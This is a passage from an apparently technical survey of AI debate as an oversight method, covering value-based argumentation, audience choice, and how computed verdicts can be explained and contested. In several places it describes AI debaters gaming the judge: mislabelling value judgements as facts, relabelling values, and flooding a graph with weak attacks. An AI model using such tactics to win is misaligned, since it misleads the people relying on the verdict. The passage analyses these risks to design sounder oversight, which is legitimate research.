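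*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions with annotated errors, so that researchers can test whether debaters find real flaws or only persuade the judge. But errors that annotators could find are easier than obfuscated ones. To test obfuscation, researchers could use Barnes and Christiano's recipe to build arguments from statements whose truth the researchers know but the debaters can't work out. The researchers would then know which step was false and could count how often each kind of judge accepted the conclusion.

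## Debates about values and the choice of audience

The debates about code and physics in the earlier sections had right answers, even when neither debater could find them, but other questions have no answer that is right for everyone. When Alice argued for Alaska and Bob for Bali, when the passport would arrive was a question of fact, but how much warm weather matters depends on the traveller.

People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the example of a dispute in which one side wants to raise taxes to promote equality and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would have the promised effect, and both regard equality and enterprise as good. They differ only on which matters more, so further evidence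 won't settle the dispute.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, use an idea from the philosopher John Searle to explain why reasonable people disagree about what to do. Beliefs have to fit the world, which is the same for everyone. But in deciding what to do, people try to make the world fit their desires, and reasonable people desire different things. Almost a fifth of US Supreme Court cases end in a five-to-four vote, although all nine judges hear the same arguments.

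### Attacks that succeed only for some audiences

Bench-Capon's value-based framework adds values to a Dung framework. Each argument has one value, which accepting the argument would promote or defend. An *audience* is an ordering of the values. If x attacks y, the attack fails when the audience prefers y's value to x's. Otherwise x *defeats* y for that audience P:

$$x \text{ defeats}_P\ y \iff x \text{ attacks } y \text{ and not } \mathrm{val}(y) \succ_P \mathrm{val}(x)$$

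An attack succeeds if the two arguments share a value or the audience has no preference between their values. Removing the failed attacks and applying an ordinary semantics to the remaining arguments and attacks shows which arguments the audience accepts.

If an audience ranks all the values and every cycle of attacks includes arguments with different values, grounded and preferred semantics give the same single set of accepted arguments for that audience. In every cycle, at least one argument attacks another with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle.

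Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it and *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does. An objectively acceptable argument can still be false, because "objectively" means only that the ranking of values doesn't affect whether the argument is accepted on this particular graph.

Suppose two AI systems debate when to release a new version of a program. They agree that the new version fixes a bug that deletes users' files, and that developers need two weeks to fix a reported security flaw.

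- **A** (safety): delay the release until the developers have fixed the flaw.
- **B** (benefit to users): release now, so that users stop losing files.

Arguments A and B attack each other because nobody can do what both recommend. If values are ignored, grounded semantics accepts neither. An audience that puts safety first ignores B's attack and accepts A, and one that puts users first does the opposite.

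Now the system defending B adds a factual argument.

- **C** (fact): the new version doesn't contain the component with the flaw, so a delay would protect nobody.

C attacks A. Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank first, because letting a preference override the facts would be wishful thinking. C therefore defeats A for both audiences.

| Arguments | Audience that puts safety first | Audience that puts users first |
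|---|---|---|
| A and B | Delay | Release now |
| A, B and C | Release now | Release now |

For the safety-first audience, A's attack on B still succeeds, but C defeats A and so defends B. The other audience already accepted B, so B is now objectively acceptable, although neither audience has changed its ranking of values.

If the critic replies that the new version does contain the component, that reply and C attack each other. Both are factual, so no ranking of values can break the tie. The users-first audience still accepts B. The safety-first audience would release if C is right and delay if the reply is right, so grounded semantics gives no answer for that audience without a tie rule. Bench-Capon lets the person being persuaded believe whichever disputed fact they like, so a persuader has to succeed whichever one they choose.

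His main example shows that values can also limit the advantage of speaking last. Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, takes some from Carla's house while she is out. The first argument is that he may use her property to save his life. The second is that this infringes her property rights, and the third is that it doesn't if he compensates her. The fourth is that nobody should die for being poor, so Hal may take the insulin without paying. Each argument attacks the one before it. In a plain Dung framework, the fourth therefore causes the first to be rejected, just as c did to r in the patch debate.

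Once values are added, the first argument, that Hal may take the insulin, survives whether the audience puts life or property first. The first and fourth arguments promote life, and the second and third promote property. If the audience puts life first, the objection about Carla's rights fails against the first argument. If it puts property first, the argument from poverty fails against the one about compensation. Values don't help in this way in the patch debate, because all five of its arguments are factual and every attack succeeds.

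### A verdict for each audience

A debate system could report which audiences accept each answer instead of naming one winner. In the release debate without C, the developer would learn that the decision depends on whether safety matters more than the benefit to users. This is more useful than reporting a tie, and more honest than declaring a winner based on an unstated ranking of values.

Such a report could become very long, because n values have n! strict rankings. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example of a British debate about speeding shows how to shorten it. The government can install speed cameras, educate drivers or do nothing. Both measures promote saving lives and compliance with speed limits, but cameras intrude on privacy (which counts as freedom) and education strains the budget. If drivers slow down when there are cameras, and slower driving saves lives, the 24 rankings of the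 four values produce only four results:

| Ranking | Number of rankings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lives or compliance first | 12 | Both measures survive, and another reason must decide |
| Budget first, then lives or compliance | 4 | Cameras |
| Freedom first, then lives or compliance | 4 | Education |
| Budget and freedom in the first two places | 4 | Neither |

On Atkinson and Bench-Capon's graph, the budget argument defeats education for an audience with the order freedom, budget, lives, compliance, although they say this order leads to education. Two questions cover all 24 rankings: whether saving lives or compliance matters more than freedom, and whether either matters more than the budget.

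Deciding whether at least one audience accepts an argument is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007) studied the related problem of finding which audiences accept it in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values, often only two. Ten values can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, which is too many for a person to read, though a computer could check them all for a small graph.

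Knowing that at least one audience accepts an argument may also be uninformative. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) gives an example with three values and six audiences in which every argument is acceptable to at least one audience, but only two are acceptable to all six.

### Who assigns the values?

Bench-Capon assumes that the debaters already agree on the arguments and the attacks, and his framework takes the value of each argument as given. In an AI debate, someone has to assign these values based on the text, and models do this with mixed success.

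*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that labels debate arguments with ten broad values, such as security, tradition and achievement. The system reached an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o prompted directly. Its precision was 0.74, so about a quarter of the labels it assigned were wrong.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each explanation that a model gave in a debate about an everyday moral dilemma with up to five values from a list of 48. The researchers measured agreement between two lists by dividing the number of values they shared by the number of different values across both. Two lists of five score 0.43 if they share three values and 0.67 if they share four. Gemini's lists scored 0.53 against a human's, 0.55 against those of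 OpenAI's GPT-5, and only 0.64 against its own when it repeated the task.

These tests allowed several values per argument, but Bench-Capon's framework allows only one. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) includes a three-sentence argument for confronting a friend who uses your things without asking. GPT-4o found four values in it: respect for personal space, personal autonomy, respect for boundaries and respect for property.

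AI debaters may make this problem worse. Li and colleagues compared debates from Chinese competitions on 60 topics with debates that AI systems generated on the same topics. The human debaters appealed to an average of 4.9 of the ten values per debate, and the AI systems appealed to between 5.4 and 5.6. The difference was clearer within single speeches, where the AI systems spread their appeals over more values. When a comparison included a human debate, university debaters who didn't know the sources picked it as more focused 74% of the time. Splitting a speech into its individual arguments would separate some of its values, but not those that a single argument combines.

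*Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* extends the framework to arguments that support more than one value. The system then needs a rule for comparing sets of values, for example to decide whether safety alone outranks privacy and low cost together.

### Relabelling and tailoring

Debaters would have good reasons to dispute the value labels. Suppose the audience puts safety first, and the system defending B says that its argument is also about safety, since losing files can be dangerous. A and B then share a value, so both attacks succeed and B gets a tie instead of a certain loss. With a users-first audience, the same relabelling would turn B's win into a tie, so a debater has to know the audience to tell whether relabelling helps.

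Presenting a value judgement as a fact gives a greater advantage, because every audience ranks fact above all other values. "This release is unacceptably risky" sounds factual, but it combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. If the system labels this argument as fact, the argument defeats B for every audience.

One defence against false value labels is to make debaters say how their argument promotes the value they claim. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme requires a proposal to state the present circumstances, the action, the resulting circumstances, the goal they achieve and the value that goal promotes. An opponent can then ask whether the goal really promotes that value, or whether the value is legitimate. *Arguments about Values* (Verheij, 2013) proposes a formal language in which debaters can argue about whether accepting an argument would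 promote or demote a value. These methods let an opponent challenge a false label, but only if the opponent has a turn in which to do so.

A debater who knows the audience can also choose arguments to suit it. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that writes out a model of the audience's beliefs and values before arguing. In simulations, its arguments shifted the audience's position. Appealing to what listeners care about is not dishonest, but a debater trained for an audience that puts safety first has little reason to mention benefits to users, even if the developer needs to know about them.

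Developers have to choose an audience during training, because a list of verdicts for different audiences doesn't determine which debater to reward. They could pick a ranking of values at random after the debaters have finished. A debater would then do best with arguments that win for as many audiences as possible, so a fact like C would be worth more than an appeal to one audience's highest-ranked value. Debaters would still be rewarded for presenting value judgements as facts.

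### Who chooses the audience?

Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that who sets the ranking of values depends on the kind of dialogue. In persuasion, the person being persuaded sets it, since nobody has to accept an argument based on someone else's values. In deliberation, a group has to decide together, so no party can impose its ranking, and part of the task is to find one that everyone can accept. A software release looks like persuasion if the developer is the only audience, but users bear much of the risk. Whoever picks the ranking should do so before seeing the arguments, as with the rule and the cut-off.

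*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) shows how much a judge's values can matter, although its judge was a language model and not a value-based framework. Two copies of OpenAI's o4-mini debated whether free will exists, one reasoning as an "Empiricist" and the other as a "Supernaturalist". A third copy scored each challenge and each reply for logic, ethics or both, and an exchange had no winner if the two scores were close. Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates with each kind of judge.

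| What the judge scored | Side that won most debates | Exchanges without a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Empiricist, 8 of 10 | 7.8% |
| Logic and ethics | Empiricist, 10 of 10 | 11.8% |
| Ethics | Supernaturalist, 9 of 10 | 73.2% |

The ethics judge followed Kant's moral philosophy, which treats people's autonomy as fundamental. It gave one of the Empiricist's replies 0.1 out of 1 because the reply concluded that people are not autonomous, and it did not weigh the neuroscience behind that conclusion. When the judge scored both logic and ethics, another of the Empiricist's replies scored 0.8 against 0.6 for the opposing argument on logic, and 0.3 against 0.5 on ethics. Both sides averaged 0.55, so nobody won the exchange.

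Bench-Capon's rule about facts is meant to prevent this. Whether free will exists is a factual question, so a preference for autonomy shouldn't cancel out evidence.

Telling a model which values to apply also didn't make its verdicts consistent. In two of the runs, the Kantian judge was given almost the same challenge to the claim that moral responsibility implies free will, and almost the same defence. It upheld the defence by 0.8 to 0.3 in one run and the challenge by the same scores in the other. The experiment covers one topic and one older model, so the size of the effect may differ in other debates.

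### Ways to reach a single decision

A developer still has to decide whether to release the software. One option is to let the audiences vote. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) considers audiences that each have a strict ranking of the values, which gives each audience its own graph of successful attacks. The result can depend on whether they vote on the ranking or on the verdict. Suppose "release now", which promotes benefit to users, faces two unanswered objections, one about safety and one about cost.

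| Ranking, highest first | Accepts "release now"? |
|---|---|
| Users, safety, cost | Yes |
| Safety, users, cost | No |
| Cost, users, safety | No |

If the three audiences vote on the verdict, they reject the release by two to one. But two of them rank users above safety, and two rank users above cost, so voting on each pair of values first would put users at the top of the combined ranking, and the release would be accepted. With other rankings, pairwise votes can form a cycle, with safety above users, users above cost and cost above safety, which leaves no combined ranking.

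Discussion could replace the vote, but its format can influence the result. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 dilemmas from an online forum, chosen because human commenters disagreed about them. When two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas, while the other two changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 conformed to earlier answers much more readily. A consensus reached this way may depend more on which model is less likely to change its verdict, or which answered first, than on which values the group can accept.

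A second option is to let debaters argue for a ranking of values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe dialogues in which a persuader first tries to change the listener's ranking and then argues for the original claim. In an extended framework, an argument can attack the attack of one argument on another. The system defending A might say that safety matters more here because a break-in can't be undone. This would attack B's attack on A, and if nobody answered it, A would win. If the other side replied that deleted files can't be recovered either, so users should come first, the two arguments about priorities would attack each other and the debate would be tied again, this time over priorities. The last speaker and the debater with the most arguments would then have the same advantages in disputes about values as in disputes about facts.

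A third option is to compute everything else and ask a person only about the values. In the release debate, the person would decide whether safety or the benefit to users matters more, though this would be unnecessary if C stood. The person wouldn't have to follow the technical arguments, and the reason for the verdict would be recorded.

The question put to the person has to be specific, because a strict ranking of values takes no account of amounts. An audience that puts safety first must delay the release for a tiny risk even if thousands of people are losing files. The same person might accept a small risk and refuse a large one. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) represents preferences as weights on the arrows, which can express such differences of degree. It may be simpler to ask the person about this particular risk and these particular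 files. Someone still has to write the question fairly, and a debater would gain a lot by influencing the wording.

Developers can also keep value questions out of debate. The safety case sketch from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) limits the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements, partly because people are expected to be less systematically biased on the remaining questions. Excluding value judgements suits training, which needs answers that are right or wrong, but the boundary is hard to maintain. One of the sketch's two systems would help developers prioritise research directions, and the right priorities depend partly on what the developers want the research to achieve.

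Even the claim "the patch is safe" contains a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable. A developer can take that judgement out of the debate by asking whether the patch will crash less than once in a million runs. The debaters then have a factual question, and the developer has made the value judgement by choosing the number.

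## Explaining and contesting a computed verdict

A developer can choose a bad limit for the crash rate, and a model can draw a wrong arrow in the argument graph. People affected by the verdict need a way to find such mistakes and get them corrected. Supporters of argument graphs often say that making this possible is the graphs' main advantage over a judge who just names a winner.

The claim combines three properties. A verdict is *transparent* if anyone can inspect the calculation behind it. It has an *explanation* if someone can learn why the winning side won. It is *contestable* if a person affected by it can challenge a particular point and have the verdict recomputed.

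Suppose a system rejects the patch because r ends at 0.344, below the cut-off of 0.5. To make this transparent, the operator only has to publish the five arguments, the four attacks, the base scores, the formula and the cut-off. An explanation has to identify which of these details mattered. Here, the objection about the bounds check kept some strength after every rebuttal, and a claim that starts at 0.5 falls below the cut-off if it loses any strength. To make the verdict contestable, there has to be a procedure for challenging it. If the defender complains that d deserves a higher score, someone has to hear the complaint, decide whether to change the score, and run the formula again.

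### Explaining the verdict

A *dispute tree* explains an all-or-nothing verdict by presenting the debate as a game. The defender's claim goes at the top. All the attacks on each of the defender's arguments go directly below it, and one reply goes below each attack. Grounded semantics accepts the claim if the defender can choose replies so that every branch ends with a defender's argument that nothing attacks.

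The patch debate has one branch: r, a, b, c, d. The defender wins because the branch ends with the defender's argument d. Without d, it would end with the critic's argument c, and the defender would lose. If the critic produces the log that contradicts the configuration file, the branch alternates between the file and the log forever, so grounded semantics doesn't accept r.

A dispute tree is easy to follow because it reads like a debate, and it can leave out redundant replies. But it contains no numbers, so it can't show why r fails under DF-QuAD when the defender has answered every attack.

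ARGORA explains numerical verdicts with counterfactuals. Jin and colleagues delete one arrow, recompute the claim, and subtract the new strength from the old one:

$$\Delta(x) = \sigma(r) - \sigma^{\ominus x}(r)$$

Here $\sigma^{\ominus x}(r)$ is the strength of r after deleting the arrow from x. A positive result means x raised the claim's strength, and a negative result means x lowered it.

Without c's attack, b keeps its base score of 0.5 instead of falling to 0.375. Argument a then drops from 0.3125 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and r rises from 0.34375 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The effect of c on r is therefore 0.34375 − 0.375 = −0.03125. The critic's point about the second caller lowered the patch's score slightly, but the patch would have failed even without it.

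ARGORA reports the most influential direct argument, the most influential argument anywhere, and the "most decisive" chain, which it finds by comparing the arguments at the outer ends of the chains. In the patch debate, argument a is both the most influential direct argument and the most influential anywhere. The most decisive chain is the whole debate, since there is only one chain.

Deletion is one way to attribute a verdict to individual arguments. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström et al., 2026) compares it with two others. A *Shapley value*, borrowed from game theory, is an argument's average effect over every order in which the arguments could be added. A *gradient* measures how fast the claim's strength changes as the argument's base score changes.

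Adding d changes r only if a, b and c are already there, which is true in 6 of the 24 possible orders. Its effect is then 0.03125, so its Shapley value, the average over all orders, is a quarter of that, about 0.008.

| Argument | Deletion | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: the patch removes a bounds check | −0.156 | −0.201 | −0.313 |
| b: the calling code limits input | +0.094 | +0.049 | +0.188 |
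| c: a second caller has no limit | −0.031 | −0.013 | −0.063 |
| d: production disables that caller | +0.031 | +0.008 | +0.063 |

The Shapley values add up to −0.156, which is how far r fell from its base score. The deletion effects add up to only −0.063, so they are not shares of the result. The gradients are most useful to someone deciding which score to dispute.

All three columns omit the most important number, r's own base score. Its gradient is 0.688, more than twice that of any argument in the table. A defender who reads only the attributions will work on a better answer to argument a, but it would be more promising to contest the operator's decision to give the patch a base score of 0.5 and require 0.5 to pass.

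Single-argument attributions also fail badly after a flood of weak attacks. In the earlier example, r has a base score of 0.8 and the critic adds 50 attacks of strength 0.1, which together lower r from 0.550 to 0.003. Deleting any one of them raises r by about 0.0003, while deleting argument a raises it by about 0.0013. ARGORA's test would therefore rank a as the most influential argument, although the 50 attacks together decided the verdict.

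Naudot and colleagues' remedy is to measure the effect of a set, such as everything one debater said. Measured this way, the 50 spurious attacks have a joint effect of −0.547. The results can still be surprising. In one of their examples, two arguments each lower a claim's strength on their own but raise it together. This can happen when both answer the same objection and each also weakens another point on the claim's side. Removing either one helps the claim because the other still answers the objection, but removing both brings the objection back.

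### Changing an argument or a score

The most direct way to contest a verdict is to add an argument. Suppose a user reports that somebody changed the production configuration yesterday, and the system adds this as an attack on d with a base score of 0.5. Grounded semantics now rejects the patch. Under DF-QuAD, the strength of r falls only from 0.344 to 0.328. The defender could then make the patch pass under DF-QuAD by adding support for r with a strength of at least 0.34375, which is enough to cancel a now that the attack on d has strengthened it.

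The other direct way to contest a verdict is to dispute a base score. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which ArgLLM wrongly called a claim false. A user noticed that the argument against the claim was fallacious and lowered that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true.

They also define two contestability properties and prove that DF-QuAD has both. An argument is *pro* if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and *con* if the number is odd. In the patch debate, b and d are pro, and a and c are con. The first property is that raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it. The second is that adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

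A property that says "never lowers" still holds when nothing changes. If d had a base score of 1, it would reduce c to zero, and disputing c's base score would then not affect the verdict. Freedman and colleagues note that quadratic energy semantics satisfies stricter versions of the properties, which require the claim's strength to change. Even then, the strength may not cross the cut-off. In the patch debate, raising d's base score to 1 brings r only to 0.375.

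The proofs also assume that the argument graph is a tree. In other graphs, an argument can help the claim along one path and hurt it along another, so a person who corrects a score may not be able to predict whether the correction will help or hurt the claim.

### Working backwards from a desired strength

A user may accept every argument but think the system gave one of them too much influence. For such cases, Yin and colleagues ask which weights on the arrows, from 0 to 1, would give the claim the strength the user wants.

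Suppose a user thinks that r should end at 0.4. Changing only the weight w on a's attack, the answer comes from

$$0.5\,(1 - 0.3125\,w) = 0.4, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = 0.64$$

Deleting c's attack on b and setting w to 0.8 also gives 0.4. Both answers satisfy Yin and colleagues' definition. It requires neither the smallest change, which a cautious operator would presumably prefer, nor a reason why the new weights are better.

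Their algorithm increases each weight by a tiny amount, measures how the claim's strength changes, and then adjusts all the weights to bring the strength closer to the target. It repeats this until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. On randomly generated graphs without cycles, it always succeeded, sometimes after restarting from different weights. The target was always halfway between the lowest and highest strengths that any weights could produce, and they prove that every strength between those two is reachable. In the patch debate, the lowest is 0.25 and the highest is 0.5. The patch can reach the cut-off only if the weight of a's attack is set to zero, which is equivalent to removing the critic's main objection.

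### Tools for challengers

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web tool for contesting ArgLLM's verdicts. It displays the tree of arguments with a slider for each base score and buttons for adding attackers and supporters. Users can upload documents as sources. They can also type information into a chat, and the system chooses where in the tree to attach it, so a model may be interpreting the user's complaint.

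Dejl and colleagues limit the generated trees to two levels to avoid overloading people. At the widest setting, with four attackers and four supporters for every argument, a tree still contains 73 arguments. The settings also include a choice of semantics. In the earlier example of one objection and two supporting tests, switching from DF-QuAD to quadratic energy would turn a failure into a pass, so a tool for real disputes would have to lock that setting.

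*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, October 2026) describes a design that focuses on recording how a verdict was challenged. AI agents label a company's equipment data and give scored arguments for each possible label. A human reviewer can accept, reject, modify or add arguments before the system stores the label. The record is meant to include the evidence, the rejected arguments, and the name and reasons of anyone who made a change.

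In the paper's invented example, an air-conditioning unit has a fault, and the possible causes are a drifting sensor and a loose damper linkage. The sensor leads by 0.907 to 0.839. The reviewer rejects an argument based on a service bulletin, because the bulletin doesn't cover this unit's serial number, and adds that replacing the sensor didn't fix the fault. The sensor's score falls to −1.016 and the linkage wins. By the paper's formula, either change alone would have made the linkage win.

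Their scoring rule makes such edits powerful. An argument with no attackers or supporters ends with a score between 0.50 and 0.73 whatever its base score, so its presence matters more than how good it is. Arguments added by people start with a base score of 0.85, at least as high as that of any agent's argument in this example. Akhtar and Freeman warn that an auditable record doesn't make a decision correct, and they haven't measured whether the process improves decisions or how much work it creates.

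### What an open calculation leaves hidden

Freedman and colleagues call ArgLLM's graph a faithful explanation because a fixed formula computes the verdict from it. That is true of this last step, but the graph doesn't show why the model gave an argument a score of 0.9, or why it drew an attack instead of a support. The model can explain these choices on request, but the user then has to trust the model's account of itself.

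ArgLLM's results suggest how much of its accuracy can depend on that hidden part. On 500 medical claims, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly. ArgLLM with one level of arguments was right 83% of the time when the model also supplied the claim's base score, but only 74% when the claim started at a neutral 0.5. A user can fully contest only the second version, in which the arguments alone decide the verdict.

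ARGORA has a similar gap when its model judge overrides the graph. The system's report records which arrow it deleted, but that arrow isn't the judge's reason for the override. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that their counterfactuals explain how the system reached a decision but don't show whether the decision fits the outside world.

The display can mislead too. In another of Akhtar and Freeman's examples, two labels scored 0.045 and 0.044, but the screen rescaled these to 1.00 and 0.99. They worry that a reviewer might take the rescaled numbers for high confidence, and recommend showing the raw numbers as well.

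Size is a harder problem. A fully connected graph of 1,000 arguments has 999,000 arrows. An operator could publish them so that anyone could inspect the verdict, but no one would read them all. Freedman and colleagues suggest using attributions to point people to the most significant parts. That is sensible for ordinary large graphs, but a list of the most influential single arguments can omit what decided the case, as the flood example shows.

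### User studies of argument graphs

An explanation also depends on whether people understand attack and defence as the semantics defines them. *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) tested this with 98 master's students in Belgrade. After a short tutorial, 57 rated arguments shown with a graph, and the other 41 rated them from the text alone.

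The graph group's answers fitted the researchers' principles more often than the other group's on all 44 items, and the difference was statistically significant on 27. People followed the principle that an unattacked argument should outrank any attacked one 73% of the time with graphs and 47% without. They followed the principle that ratings should depend only on the pattern of attacks, not on the subject, 64% of the time with graphs and 25% without.

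Higher agreement may not mean better judgement. A third principle requires people to give every unattacked argument the maximum strength, but DF-QuAD itself doesn't do this when the argument's base score is below the maximum. Vesic and colleagues think this principle is too strong, because people may have good reasons to doubt a statement that nobody has attacked.

A larger study found no benefit from showing people the argument graph in the case that matters most here, where one argument defends another. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, gave 1,048 people three arguments in a chain. In one version, A was "it won't rain today", B was "the clouds mean it will rain", and C was "clouds of this kind don't produce rain". C defeats B and so defends A, so A should outrank B. Only 10% to 17% of people, depending on the version,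 rated the arguments in the required order, and showing them the graph made no significant difference. On average, they rated B above A.

This is the patch debate stopped after b. If people judged it the same way, they would rate the objection about the bounds check above the claim that the patch is safe, even though the defender had answered the objection. Petrović and colleagues suggest that A may have scored badly because it was given without a reason. Rating such a claim low isn't obviously irrational, and r is also given without a reason. Their participants also had no tutorial.

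*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) reports a second experiment that partly replicated the Belgrade results. Graphs again helped with the original principles but not with new ones, including the one about defended arguments. A brief tutorial and having people draw the graph themselves each improved several scores. Drawing isn't easy, however. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), participants usually recognised which statements in a dialogue were related but had trouble marking the type of link.

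People also don't fully regain confidence in an argument once someone has defended it. *New experiments on reinstatement and gradual acceptability of arguments* found that they rated defended arguments lower than the same arguments presented alone. Teaching them the theory raised the ratings but didn't close the gap. Similarly, DF-QuAD restores r only to 0.375 after b. Grounded semantics restores r completely, so its verdicts may need more explaining.

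These experiments tested whether people agree with a semantics, not whether they can find a mistake in a verdict. Jin and colleagues leave user studies to future work, as do Yin and colleagues, and Dejl and colleagues report none. A more useful test would be to plant a wrong arrow in a graph and count how many people find and correct it.

### When a challenge becomes manipulation

A challenge also gives the challenger an extra turn after everyone else has finished, so under grounded semantics it can often reverse the verdict. Under DF-QuAD, if additions to the patch debate entered with a base score of 0.85, as in Akhtar and Freeman's design, one new attack on r would cut its strength to 0.052, and one new support would raise it to 0.769. The guarantees that Freedman and colleagues prove apply equally to honest and dishonest corrections.

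Weights give a challenger even more freedom. If the patch debate includes the week of stress tests as support for r, different weights can produce any strength from 0.25 to 0.75. Whoever sets the weights can therefore get either verdict without changing the arguments, and Yin and colleagues' algorithm would find the weights needed.

Some restrictions on challenges seem necessary. The other side should be able to answer a challenge, and the challenger should have to give evidence for any new score. It would also help if users had to commit to a score before seeing the recomputed verdict. If a slider updates the verdict as it moves, a user can keep moving it until the verdict changes. But hiding the verdict also makes it harder for honest users to learn from counterfactuals which challenges are worth making.

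The operator also has to decide who may appeal a verdict. A user who would be harmed by a crash has a reason to appeal, but so does the losing debater, because its training rewards it for winning one.

### A judge's written reasons

A holistic judge can explain its verdict in a sentence that readers can follow without a tutorial, like "The defender never showed that the second caller is disabled." It can also mention things that the arrows in an argument graph don't represent, such as an evasive answer or a long run of absurd objections from one side.

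Freedman and colleagues object that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so refuting the stated reason may not change the verdict. A challenger can give the judge new evidence and ask again, but some model judges give different verdicts on the same input, so a new verdict may not be due to the evidence. With a saved graph, the challenger can compute exactly how one correction affects the verdict.

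Much of the usefulness of a graph's explanation still comes from the wording of the arguments. Jin and colleagues gave ARGORA a fabricated report of a ransomware attack, using three copies of the small model Qwen3-14B as experts. The experts identified four planted inconsistencies, including an extortion site whose address contained the victim's name, a practice this gang avoids. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b called the report real. This was a single test case, but a reader could check the point about the address without knowing DF-QuAD, and a judge could have written it in prose.

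Operators can also make written reasons contestable by adopting a rule that if a challenger shows a stated reason is false, the verdict lapses and a different judge hears the debate. Appeal courts do something similar when they send a case back because of an error in the judgment. The same rule could cover a computed verdict if the operator required a written reason for every base score and arrow, though a debate with hundreds of arrows would then have hundreds of reasons to check.
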